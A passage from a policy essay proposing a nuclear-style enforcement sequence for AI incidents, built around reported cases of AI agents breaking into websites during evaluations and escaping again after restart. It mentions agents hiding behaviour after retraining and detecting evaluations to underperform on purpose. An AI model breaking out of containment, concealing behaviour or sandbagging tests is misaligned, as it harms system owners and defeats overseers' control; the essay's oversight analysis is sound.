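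Without such a rule, a regulator would have little to put in a notice of violation. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who that would be when an AI agent acts by itself.

| Step | Illustration | What happened | Did the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs | 12 August | OpenAI had records to search, but how much it kept is not public | Not clearly. The EU code covers only serious incidents |
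| Early notice | 15 August | 10 September | No in California or Australia, doubtful in the EU |
| Interim restriction | 19 August | None made public | No. The EU can impose one only if the risk is urgent and serious |
| Written cause analysis | 11 September | Technical briefing on 22 September | Only under the EU code, if the incident was serious |
| Notice of violation | 25 September | None made public | No. The EU could send preliminary findings |
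| Reply | 16 October | None made public | No. The EU invites one after preliminary findings |
| Corrective deadline | 30 November | None made public | No, unless the Commission set one |
| Independent test before closure | 14 December | None made public | No. The federal practices recommend replaying the incident |

The early notice follows New York's 72-hour rule and would contain little more than the date, the target and a short description. After the real email, officials took five days to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. If they had responded to the early notice as quickly, they would have closed the flaw on 20 August, 62 days after the breach, instead of on 15 September, 88 days after it.

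A notice that describes a security hole could help other hackers exploit it. That is a reason to keep the notice confidential until the agency has closed the hole, but not to send it late. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, similarly calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors". The regulator would also have to provide a secure address that somebody watches, unlike the public inbox that OpenAI used.

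Engineers also shouldn't have to write a long report while an agent is still loose. In this sequence, they could contain it at once without asking permission, and would need the regulator's approval only to lift the restriction. Rebuilding a compromised system may erase evidence needed for the investigation, so staff would have to copy the logs first, which takes much less time than analysing them.

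The cause analysis is due 30 days after 12 August. OpenAI spent about that long on its own investigation before it contacted Australia, so the deadline looks feasible. If the company still didn't know the cause, it could say so and give a date for its next update.

The notice of violation would state the rule that OpenAI broke and the evidence. OpenAI would then have 21 days to dispute the finding or propose a repair and a completion date. If the regulator accepted the date, it would make it a binding deadline. If OpenAI missed the deadline, it could face a fine or a longer restriction. The main difference from the EU's present procedure is that the reply would have to contain a plan.

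A regulator could not run the whole sequence for every trivial event. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three intrusions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a billion runs would produce around 21,000 intrusions. The true figure would probably be much lower, because the three cases came from tests of hacking skill, but the number of reports is still a serious objection. The EU code already lets a company add similar incidents to its report on the first if they occur within the reporting period. A regulator could go further and accept a monthly summary of near misses, reserving notices of violation for cases where an agent enters somebody else's system or the same safeguard fails repeatedly.

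### When nobody knows the lasting repair

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and some life-science research as "security-critical" sectors. Its mandatory reporting scheme would start only after a model is deployed, so it would miss incidents that occur during testing, as several did in 2026.

The comparison is weakest for repairs. A chemical plant that missed a valve test can still test the valve and replace it if it sticks. An AI developer may not know why its agent broke into a website, and its engineers may disagree about the cause. More training could make the behaviour rarer without ending it, or teach the agent to hide it. The federal practices recommend that repairs after an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make later cases harder to detect.

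The regulator can set a deadline for containing the agent even if nobody knows how to fix its behavior. In the Medicare example, the interim restriction could limit similar agents to an approved list of websites. OpenAI could also install a monitor that halts any agent that starts probing a site's internal files. These are ordinary engineering tasks, and an inspector can check them by trying to reach a forbidden website. For retraining, the regulator could set a date for a progress report and keep the restriction until the agent passes an independent test. The company would have a commercial reason to finish retraining, because a research agent that can visit only approved websites is worth less.

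The test should come before a restart, since OpenAI's agents got out again in July a day after the company let its evaluations resume. The federal practices now recommend checking that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before agents run again. They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

A clean test proves less about an agent's behaviour than about a valve. Suppose that an agent breaks out with probability *p* on each run. The chance of seeing no breakout in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and this falls to 5% when

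*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester who saw no breakouts in 3,000 runs could rule out, with 95% confidence, a breakout rate above one in 1,000. An agent just below that rate could still break out almost 1,000 times in a million runs. The tester would need about three million runs without a breakout to rule out a rate above one in a million. I would therefore put more weight on limiting what an agent can reach than on evidence that it has stopped trying to break out.

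The test also has to resemble real work, because a model may detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform, much as Volkswagen's software recognised laboratory tests. The EU code includes this behaviour in its definition of deception. The tester also has to examine each step the agent takes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Such a check could miss an agent that broke into a government website to get a correct figure for medical spending.

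A developer may also replace a model before the corrective deadline. The order should then apply to the replacement, or the developer could close the case by releasing a new model with the same fault.

These difficulties make the nuclear procedure harder to copy. But the NRC also sets deadlines before a lasting repair is available, as it did for the nozzle inspections that Davis-Besse wanted to postpone.

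### Would the regulator be able to judge the repair?

A regulator that doesn't understand AI models might accept a useless fix or insist on a harmful one. Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had about 140 staff, including 40 working on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These new staff will oversee developers whose employees know the models far better.

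America's AI testing body is weaker than Britain's. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small body within the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of closer ties with the White House think they could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings.

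Outside experts can supply some of the missing knowledge, and the Commission can already appoint them to evaluate a model. Checking whether an agent can reach a forbidden website takes much less expertise than explaining why it tried, so even a small agency could verify containment. That agency would still need enough skilled staff to choose the experts, question their results and keep a case open when the developer insists the problem is solved.
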